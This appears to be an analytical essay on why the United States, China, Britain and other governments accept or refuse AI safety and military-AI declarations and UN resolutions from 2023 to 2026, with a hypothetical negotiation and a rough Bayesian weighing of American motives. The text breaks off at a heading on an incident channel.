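# Why governments decline AI safety pledges, and how to find out what would lead them to sign

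## What governments are asked to sign and what a refusal can mean

On 5 February 2026, the United States and China declined to endorse a declaration on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Sixteen days later, both endorsed a different AI declaration in New Delhi.

Neither declaration is legally binding, so fear of a legal duty can't explain the difference. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed up to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The New Delhi text is about AI in general and has no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The two governments may sign vague texts and refuse specific ones, but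 the hosts, subjects and other signatories also differed, and a list of names doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Kinds of pledge and ways of joining

A pledge is any promise a government makes to others about its own conduct. A pledge that isn't legally binding is a political commitment, and political commitments make up most of what governments have jointly agreed about AI so far.

The most familiar form of pledge is the summit declaration. A host government circulates a draft, the delegations negotiate the wording, and each government then decides whether to let the host add its name. The standard example is the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including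 the United States and China.

At Bletchley these governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Their commitments were modest. They agreed to study the risks they share, make their own policies at home, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The text contains no prohibitions and no provision for the signatories to check on one another, and it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Bletchley is therefore good evidence that Washington and Beijing can accept the same description of the danger, but rather weak evidence of what either would accept in an agreement that constrained them.

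A government missing from a list of signatories has not always refused to sign. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. Thirty-five governments signed at A Coruña, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, still without the United States or China.

At the United Nations, the usual instrument is a General Assembly resolution. Member states do not sign it; each has one vote and can vote yes, vote no or abstain. An adopted resolution is a recommendation that members have no legal duty to follow. The same sponsors can use both routes. The Netherlands and South Korea, the countries behind the series of military AI summits that reached A Coruña in 2026, also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school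 of international studies.

A leaders' statement, in which two or more heads of government announce a shared view, is looser still. It may be a joint text or only one side's account of a conversation. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television channel that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

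The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement, governed by international law, by which states or international organisations with the power to make treaties intend to create legal rights and duties. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations.

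Governments join declarations and treaties differently. To endorse a summit declaration, a government tells the host that it supports the text, and no further step is needed. Journalists and diplomats often call this "signing", which is harmless unless it is confused with signing a treaty. With most important treaties, signing is only the first step. A government that signs authenticates the text, signals that it is willing to proceed, and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification then binds the state to the treaty itself. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to get approval at home and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A state that joins after others have negotiated and signed the treaty can accede, which has the same legal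 effect as ratifying.

A government can sign a binding AI treaty without yet being bound by it. On 5 September 2024, the United States signed the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories by October 2026, China not among them. Only the European Union had ratified by then, so the convention was not yet in force.

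### Positions, interests and reservation points

A position is what a government says it wants or refuses. For example, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A government's interest is the reason behind its position, and a different text or forum might satisfy that interest. Bessent described an American interest when he argued that US laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with that interest can reject global rules and still accept, at the same meeting, a line about humans and major military operations, which Bessent said had nothing to do with competition.

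Negotiators also speak of a reservation point, which is the worst terms a government would accept rather than have no agreement. This is unrelated to a "reservation" in treaty law, which is a statement by which a state excludes or alters certain provisions as they apply to itself. A condition for signing is a change in the text, forum, membership, checking or circumstances that a state requires before it will join.

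An invented case may help to distinguish these meanings. A country called Arvia leads a military alliance and invites some outsiders to the alliance's summit. There it proposes a declaration committing governments to report any dangerous AI failure in their power grids to the alliance's secretariat within 72 hours. Belmar, one of the outsiders, refuses to sign, and its spokesman says it will not accept foreign supervision of its grid. Arvia's diplomats take this to mean that the reporting duty is too heavy. The next year they extend the deadline to a week, but Belmar refuses again.

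Belmar doesn't want a rival's alliance to learn where its grid is weak. It has no objection to reporting itself, and would like to see other countries' reports. When a third country takes the original text to a UN agency in which Belmar has a seat, with reports now going to that agency, Belmar signs, even though the 72-hour deadline remains. It has changed its position without changing its interest. The new forum was its condition for signing, and the extra four days that Arvia offered were a concession on something Belmar didn't care much about.

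Suppose that in the UN agency Belmar's reservation point is 24 hours, meaning it would accept any deadline at least that long, and Arvia's is 120 hours, meaning it would think the declaration worthless with a longer one. Then any deadline from 24 to 120 hours is at least as good for both as no agreement. Within that range, Arvia wants a shorter deadline and Belmar wants a longer one. If Arvia knew Belmar would accept 24 hours, it would ask for that and might well get it.

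Belmar had no such number in the alliance's forum, because it would not have signed there whatever the deadline. A reservation point depends on the whole package of text, forum, members and means of checking compliance. Even an honest answer about how far a government would go on a single clause can therefore become useless once the rest of the package changes.

### What a refusing government may be objecting to

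Belmar's quarrel was with the forum, which is one of six things that a refusing government may have in its sights:

1. The content, meaning what the text would have the government do or stop doing. All the nuclear-armed states either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained, which fits the view of RSIS that such states want no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. Content can also be too thin. The UK declined the Paris summit declaration of February 2025 partly because it didn't do enough on "harder questions around national security", in the words of a spokesperson quoted in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.
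2. The wording. Here the government could live with the duties but not with the language around them. The United States declined the same Paris text, and CSIS reported that it chafed at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges, though Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* called the precise American reasons unclear.
3. The forum, meaning where governments make the pledge and which body looks after it. In June 2026 the US official Jacob Helberg rejected efforts at a global governance framework for AI while unveiling a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Three months later the United States stayed out of a call by some twenty nations for a global oversight body, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*.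 It's hard to separate forum from content in these cases, since a global body would presumably also make rules.
4. The sponsor. Several people at A Coruña said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, which has little to do with AI. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration of their own in San Francisco on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. One can imagine Beijing refusing a text from that group even if it agreed with every line.
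5. The lack of verification, which is the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement. A government may like a rule, intend to obey it, and still refuse because it has no way of knowing whether anyone else will. (A government that refuses because inspectors *would* come is objecting to content.)
6. The absence of a rival from the pledge. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments at A Coruña as being in a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which each side does better by not restraining itself, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The United States and China both stayed out at A Coruña. Their absence alone doesn't reveal whether either stayed out because of the other.

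These reasons overlap, and a government can refuse for several of them at once, but they need different remedies. Softening the text won't persuade a government that dislikes the sponsor, and it may put off one that already thought the text too weak, as the UK did in Paris.

A government may also refuse without objecting to anything. If others value its signature, it can hold out for something in return, such as money, a trade concession or a seat on the governing body. Trump and Xi discussed both trade and military AI at their Shenzhen meeting, so leaders have at least one setting where they could make such a swap, though that isn't evidence that anyone has offered one. A government holding out this way will usually talk as if it had an objection of principle, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind of refusal it is until somebody makes an offer.

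### Who talks to whom, and why they hold back

Diplomats sort talks between states into tracks. Track one talks are official and involve people with instructions from their governments, such as those who will staff the AI safety channel that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Track two talks are unofficial and involve influential private people, such as scientists, retired generals and former ambassadors. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity, so that the officials can speak a little more freely and their governments can disown what they said.

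One cannot simply ask a government for its reservation point in any of these settings and expect the truth. Belmar keeps quiet about its 24 hours because it would lose the other 48 that it got if it revealed the number. It has good reason to claim that 72 is already painful. Arvia knows this and discounts such claims, so Belmar would struggle to be believed even if 72 really were its limit. Governments also have to consider other audiences, because a concession mentioned privately to one partner can become the next partner's opening demand or a scandal at home.

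Sometimes a government has no position to hide because it hasn't made up its mind. Its defence and trade ministries may want different things, and nobody may make them settle the disagreement until there is an actual text to sign by a set date.

Every kind of evidence is partial. Public statements and votes show a government's position, but only the reasons it chose to publish. Offers in official (track one) talks come from people with authority, but each offer is also a bargaining move. People in unofficial (track two) talks can explore ideas that officials can't, but they may not know their government's limits and can't commit it to anything. Surveys mostly reach people who won't make the decision. In a simulated negotiation, the players have to invent the worst terms their government would accept, or take them from whoever wrote their instructions.

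The agreement a government finally signs is stronger evidence, but it also gives only a bound on what the government could accept. Belmar's signature in the UN agency proves that it could accept a deadline of 72 hours there, but Arvia couldn't learn from it whether Belmar could also have accepted 24 hours. Belmar's earlier refusals prove less, because a government that turns down a package may be unable to accept it or may be waiting for a better one.

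## Votes, explanations of vote, and the texts a state signed or refused

The cheapest way to find out why a government refused a pledge is to read what it has already published, since the documents are mostly free and nobody has to grant an interview. A researcher collects the government's votes, statements and speeches on AI over several years, then compares the texts it accepted with those it refused.

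### Collecting the record and weighing it

Votes are the least ambiguous of these records. At the UN, texts on military AI go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, and texts on AI and development go first to the Second Committee. Every member state sits on both committees, and a text that passes in committee then goes to the full Assembly, so a state usually votes on it twice.

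Delegations can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. In 2025 they voted separately on 14 paragraphs of one resolution on military AI, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a tally by Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the committee. These votes are about the most direct public evidence of which clause a government dislikes.

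Many governments follow a vote with an explanation of vote, a short statement of their reasons. Some also write at greater length, as when a 2024 resolution on military AI asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. Leaders' speeches on AI are now plentiful too. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's annual general debate brought up AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), compared with five in 2022.

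Some of these sources deserve more weight than others. A president's speech has the most authority but usually the least detail. An explanation of vote concerns one named text, and diplomats normally write it on instructions from their capital, so few sources are better evidence of why a state refused that text. A joint explanation is weaker evidence of any one government's reasons, because it contains only the reasons that all the governments involved could accept. A statement from an unnamed spokesperson is weaker still.

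Governments all write their explanations of vote for an audience, whether allies, voters or rivals. So it is safer to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and check what the government did when the next text lacked the feature it had objected to.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of this sort in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, two Chinese proposals for an AI law and papers from AI companies, mostly from 2023 or later.

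Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and tagged each relevant passage with the risk or governance method it discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive of AI policy. They tagged 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then separately graded the overlap between the countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved their disagreements through discussion. They did not calculate a formal measure of how often the coders agreed, so it's hard to know whether another team would give the same grades.

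They found at least moderate overlap in every category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strong on the concerns that users know too little about the AI systems they deal with and that these systems are unreliable. There was less agreement about what to do. Overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, experts and officials together, moderate on testing, outside audits and licensing, and weak on liability and the disclosure of information.

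The "moderate" grades hide some real differences. Both countries' documents support testing AI models before release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the risk of chemical and biological weapons as how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. The CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Two governments could therefore endorse the same sentence about testing for dangerous capabilities with different tests in mind. This may make the sentence easier to sign, but it makes a signature weaker evidence of which tests a government supports.

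The American side of the comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own public. Their results are therefore a list of subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, but poor evidence of what either would sign.

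A company's position can also differ from its government's. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined a set of corporate safety pledges at the AI summit in Seoul, but China did not join the governments' statement there.

### Who accepted what

The table below lists the main AI texts of 2023 to 2026. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that met in A Coruña in 2026. Most of the entries for the two General Assembly resolutions come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It lists the states that voted against each resolution, but lists abstentions only for the one on military AI (80/58). "Not opposed" therefore means a state voted yes on 80/58 or did not vote. China's abstention on the nuclear resolution (80/23) comes from RSIS.

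| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution 80/58 on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
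| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN Second Committee draft on civilian AI, November 2026 | Objected | Not a co-sponsor | Criticised |

None of the three refused every text. The American column varies much more clearly by president than by subject. Under Biden, the United States accepted both military texts. Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, it has accepted only the New Delhi text. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, pointed out the same change at the UN, where the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025.

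The obvious explanation for Washington's different responses to the Seoul text of 2024 and the A Coruña text of 2026 is that the administration had changed. A researcher who compares the two texts to find the clause that put Washington off may therefore find none. For the United States, it makes more sense to compare texts that the same administration accepted and refused.

### The American vote against resolution 80/58

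Resolution 80/58 asked very little of states. It called on them to work on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against.

In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, its delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American warfighters, and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

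The American complaint is mostly about what the resolution might lead to. The only new activity it arranged was a three-day meeting, and the American delegate did not identify any current duty that the United States would find burdensome. If the delegate's account is honest, weakening the text would achieve nothing, because it already required very little.

The Assembly also voted separately on the paragraph that set up the Geneva talks, and approved it by 149 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Five states voted against the whole resolution, so at least two of them did not vote against the talks.

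Near the end of the statement, the American delegate seemed to set a condition, saying that "we welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Taken literally, this means that the forum is the problem and a different one would solve it.

Three pieces of evidence bear on whether to take it literally. The first is in the same document. Before turning to AI, the delegate said the United States was pleased to join the consensus on a resolution about security in cyberspace, and recognised the importance of the UN mechanism that would continue that work. The United States complained about the cost and dissociated itself from several paragraphs of an earlier report, but still joined the consensus. It can evidently accept a UN process on a related subject, so any objection to the forum must be specific to AI.

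Three months later, the United States declined to endorse the outcome of the REAIM summit in A Coruña. The summit was held outside the UN, in a series on military AI started by the same two countries that had sponsored the resolution. A government that objected only to the UN should have found the A Coruña text easier to accept, so the refusal suggests that the United States had other objections. The two texts also differed in content, since A Coruña's laid down principles for armed forces, whereas 80/58 mainly arranged a meeting.

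What a government funds is also some evidence of its position. In the summer of 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set up a centre on AI, peace and security. Its head, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Funding research does not commit a government to accepting a rule, but it suggests that the government does not want to keep the UN out of military AI entirely.

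The evidence suggests that "control" mattered more than "UN" in the American statement. The United States tolerates UN bodies that study AI and welcomes discussions elsewhere, but it has been much less willing to sign common principles for armed forces, whoever is hosting. Its general sentence about welcoming engagement did not commit it to sign anything.

### China and the military summits

China is an easier case in one respect, because Xi Jinping has led it throughout. Its government endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action at Seoul in 2024 or the text at A Coruña.

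The absence of a rival can't explain China's refusal to sign at Seoul in 2024, since the United States signed. General dislike of the REAIM series can't explain it either, since China had signed a REAIM text a year and a half earlier. Nor does Beijing refuse texts simply because Washington backs them. In 2024 it co-sponsored a US-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, as Siddiqui and colleagues note.

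Between The Hague and Seoul, the text became more specific and the host changed to an American ally in China's neighbourhood. The Seoul statement added the principle of human control where AI meets nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which counts 60 signatories. China did not sign, but two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

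One reading is that China accepted the principle but disliked the setting. A pledge made with the American president presents China as one of two great powers, while at Seoul it would have been one of sixty states. The other reading is that the wording mattered. A pledge about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" is narrow and leaves a government free to put AI in its early-warning radars and communications. China's abstention on resolution 80/23 fits this second reading well, because the resolution uses the broader phrase "command, control and communications", which covers those systems.

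Comparing the texts can't show whether the setting or the scope made the difference, because both changed together. To separate them, someone would have to offer China the broad wording in a two-country statement, or the narrow wording at a REAIM summit. Neither happened at A Coruña. The understanding Trump and Xi later reached in Shenzhen, about humans and major military operations, was again between the two leaders alone.

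### Why the United States and Britain signed in New Delhi but not in Paris

The summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 make a better comparison. They belong to the same series of general AI summits, they took place a year apart, and neither the American nor the British government changed in between.

Both texts are warm and rather vague. The Paris statement's title promises "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI "for People and the Planet", and the motto of the New Delhi declaration is the welfare and happiness of all. The differences are in the clauses underneath:

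- On governance, the Paris signatories wanted closer cooperation to coordinate the international governance of AI, and they cited the UN's Global Digital Compact among the frameworks to build on. In New Delhi they took note of a number of voluntary and non-binding initiatives.
- On safety, the Paris text calls for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, with international frameworks in mind. The New Delhi text keeps "secure" and "trustworthy", and its means are technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry.
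- On the environment, "sustainable for people and the planet" in Paris gave way to energy efficiency in New Delhi.
- On society and markets, the Paris text mentions gender equality and linguistic diversity, and it warns against concentrated markets. The emphasis in New Delhi was on access to AI, skills and economic growth.

All of these changes move the text towards what the Trump administration says it likes. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Washington's own documents also lend some support to reports that the Paris language on inclusivity and the environment irritated the Americans. In its November 2025 statement at the UN, the United States insisted that references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals had no place in a report on cyberspace. A few days earlier, it had abstained on a nuclear disarmament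 text favoured by Japan, partly over the same two subjects, according to the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear weapons. It abstained even though it supported the approach "at the heart of this resolution", which suggests that wording alone can keep the United States from voting for a text.

It is harder to say whether the wording was decisive in Paris, because the governance clause also changed, and the host changed from France to India. Any one of these changes might have been enough.

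The British case is odder. The British spokesperson complained that the Paris text treated national security too thinly and offered too little practical clarity about global governance. Both complaints were that the text was too weak. Yet Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no firmer on either point, so weakness may not have been the real obstacle.

Perhaps British ministers cared less by then, or decided that standing apart a second time wasn't worth the trouble. Britain may also have wanted to avoid opposing the United States, which refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. Britain's conduct at these two summits fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, and Britain doesn't always follow the United States, since it signed at A Coruña when the United States did not. Still, the British signature in New Delhi suggests that the reasons Britain gave for refusing in Paris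 were incomplete.

### Refusing to endorse one's own policy

The hardest vote to understand was on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a joint paper from August 2022 in which the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. Resolution 80/23, adopted in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, centres on the same principle, but all three countries voted against it.

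France explained the vote for all three governments. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) devotes one sentence to their stated reason, which is that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeat their commitment to human control in almost the same words as in 2022.

Taken alone, this is a thin reason for voting against one's own policy. The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), suggests several better ones:

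1. The promise of 2022 was the three governments' own statement of what they would do. In the resolution, the other states "demand" it of them.
2. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines on the subject, and to inform relevant forums about how they carry them out. Nothing in the quoted promise of 2022 requires that.
3. It opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. States that rely on nuclear deterrence tend not to enjoy voting for this.
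4. It puts the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The three governments had a small but valid point about benefits. The resolution mentions opportunities, but only for using AI to help with disarmament and reduce nuclear risks. It doesn't mention others, such as better early warning.

Delegations voted separately on only two paragraphs of the resolution. If the draft's numbering matches the adopted text's, one was the preamble's list of AI's technical failings, including malfunctions and hallucinations, and the other was the decision to return to the subject next year. The United States, Britain, France and Russia requested votes on the resolution, but no state requested a separate vote on the demand for human control.

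This fits the stated reason fairly well, since a government that thinks a text is one-sided about AI would want to single out the paragraph on AI's failings. It also fits a preference the United States stated on the same day as the joint explanation. It said it would like the yearly nuclear resolutions to come up only every two or three years, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year", and a new annual item on AI went against that preference.

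Russia and Pakistan had different complaints. According to RSIS, Russia thought it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, and Pakistan thought the text too narrow because it left out risks beyond command and control. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the Western three. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers really wanted to prevent a new expectation about their behaviour, which even a non-binding text can create.

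Russia's complaint is the most useful of these because it includes a condition, that the nuclear powers talk first. As of early 2025 there was little sign of that happening. The five recognised nuclear powers' long-running dialogue on reducing nuclear risks did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The sponsors of a resolution can test such reasons fairly easily. They could add a paragraph on AI's benefits to the next version and see whether the three Western votes change. If they don't, the omission wasn't the obstacle, and the sponsors can try changing the word "demands" next. This is slow, at one attempt a year, but the evidence comes from the government's behaviour.

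### The divided vote of November 2026

In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A vote on civilian AI that autumn was more revealing.

In late November the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

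The text appears mild, and even includes a statement that governments should respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Yet 57 states voted against it, compared with five against the resolution on military AI a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that governments gave mostly procedural reasons. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

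None of these reported reasons mentions who wrote the text. But the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and it's hard to believe that this played no part. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, saw it as a contest between camps, saying that supporters wanted a digital future free of diktat from certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant. Diplomats have a strong incentive to leave dislike of a sponsor out of an explanation of vote, so this method will tend to miss it. The number of votes against a mild text may be a better sign of it than the statements.

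In 2025 Russia voted against both resolutions on military AI. In 2026 it was promoting the UN as the place to discuss AI, in a draft that excluded military uses. A researcher who asked only whether Russia accepts the UN as a forum for AI would get a different answer each year, because Russia's position depends on the subject and probably on who drafts the text.

Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. If that reason is sincere, a fund for those countries' travel could change Zambia's vote.

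### Putting rough numbers on the American refusals

The evidence so far points in several directions, and Bayesian updating is a rule for combining it. An analyst first assigns a probability to each explanation. When a new fact arrives, the analyst multiplies each probability by the fact's likelihood, meaning how probable the fact would be if that explanation were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

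The example below illustrates this with the United States under Trump. The likelihoods are rough judgements rather than measurements, and other people would choose different ones.

Three objections could explain the American refusals. Washington may object to what the texts say about AI, to the UN as the forum, or to any multilateral text that adds to its duties, whatever the subject or host. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third.

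| | Content | UN as forum | Any added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of voting no on 80/58 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the vote | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood of refusing A Coruña | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability after A Coruña | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood of signing New Delhi | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Probability after New Delhi | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

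The vote against 80/58 changes the probabilities very little, even though it came with the fullest statement of reasons, because a no vote was likely under all three explanations. The refusal at A Coruña accounts for most of the change. A government that objected only to the UN would probably have accepted a text from elsewhere, so the refusal has a likelihood of 0.2 under the forum explanation, and the probability of that explanation falls from 0.36 to 0.12.

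The New Delhi text then helps a little to separate the other two. It contained no new duties, so a government opposed to them could sign it. A government that disliked the statements about AI in these texts might or might not have signed, depending on how many of those statements remained.

The final column is highest at 0.50, but that lead is far from conclusive and depends heavily on the 0.2. Some people at the summit suspected that Washington stayed out at A Coruña largely because of its quarrels with its European allies. If they were right, even a government that objected only to the UN might well have refused, and the 0.2 should be more like 0.6. The results would then be about 0.28 for content, 0.33 for the forum and 0.39 for added duties, so the three would be close to level again.

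The calculation also assumes that the explanations exclude one another, but a government could easily hold all three objections. It has no column for the sponsor. It treats the three acts as separate pieces of evidence, but the same few officials may have been responsible for all three, in which case it counts one decision more than once.

The calculation leaves out signatures from the Biden years because they are evidence about a different administration. When Trump leaves office, the evidence from his administration will have to be left out for the same reason, and a researcher would then have to start again from close to one third each.

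The most useful new evidence would be a text that gave the United States real duties on a subject it cares about, and the San Francisco declaration on sensitive AI technology may be one. If its signatories took on real duties, the third explanation is wrong as it stands, and the United States may instead object to multilateral duties that someone else has drafted.

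## Offers and replies in official talks between the United States and China

A researcher who relies on votes and summit texts may wait a year for the next useful one. In official talks, a government can make a concrete proposal and get an answer within days, but outsiders usually see only the readouts, the short summaries each government publishes after a meeting.

### How a proposal draws out a position

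The least formal tool is what diplomats call a non-paper, a written proposal of a page or two. It has no letterhead or signature, so the government that wrote it can disown it if the other side reacts badly. The other side can mark it up without having formally received anything, which makes it useful for finding out which wording is contentious.

Before a meeting, officials may hold a scoping call to agree on what it will cover. A subject that one side refuses to put on the agenda is a fair clue to its limits. A working group brings specialists together repeatedly on one or two narrow subjects, and the seniority and expertise of the people each government sends give some idea of how seriously it takes those subjects. A leaders' meeting can settle what officials couldn't, and it gives ministries a deadline for deciding their positions. But it tends to produce only a sentence or two, and both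 leaders want something to announce.

The other side can accept, amend, delay or ignore a proposal. Suppose Arvia sends Belmar a non-paper (an unofficial document) proposing that both countries report power-grid failures to the UN agency within 72 hours. If Belmar accepts, Arvia still doesn't know the most Belmar would have agreed to.

An amendment is usually more useful. If Belmar keeps the deadline but deletes the duty to name the failed substation, Arvia learns which requirement worries Belmar. Amendments can mislead, since a government may ask for three changes hoping to get one. Still, redrafting takes work, and a government that never intends to sign has less reason to do it.

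Delay is harder to interpret. "We are studying your proposal" may mean that Belmar's ministries disagree, that Belmar is waiting for a presidential visit to agree, or that it hopes Arvia will lose interest. Silence is even weaker evidence, especially public silence, because Belmar may be replying in private.

### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the Geopolitechs newsletter, compares the two governments' official summaries. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the talks produced no joint statement or agreed project. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions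 on their AI industry.

The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from the technical agencies, while the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. Geopolitechs infers that China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, while the United States treated them as a way to manage risk. If so, a technical proposal in Geneva would have gone to people poorly placed to answer it.

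Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement followed a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to the Washington think tank CNAS in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

China probably resisted because a negotiation might have ended in limits on its smaller arsenal, and was willing to accept one sentence that limited nothing it was building. In the summer of 2024, an observer could easily have taken that resistance as a refusal of the principle.

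AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, another newsletter article, credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. The talks may have helped, but if the statement took a year of diplomacy, that work began about six months before Geneva. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for roughly two years.

### The incident channel

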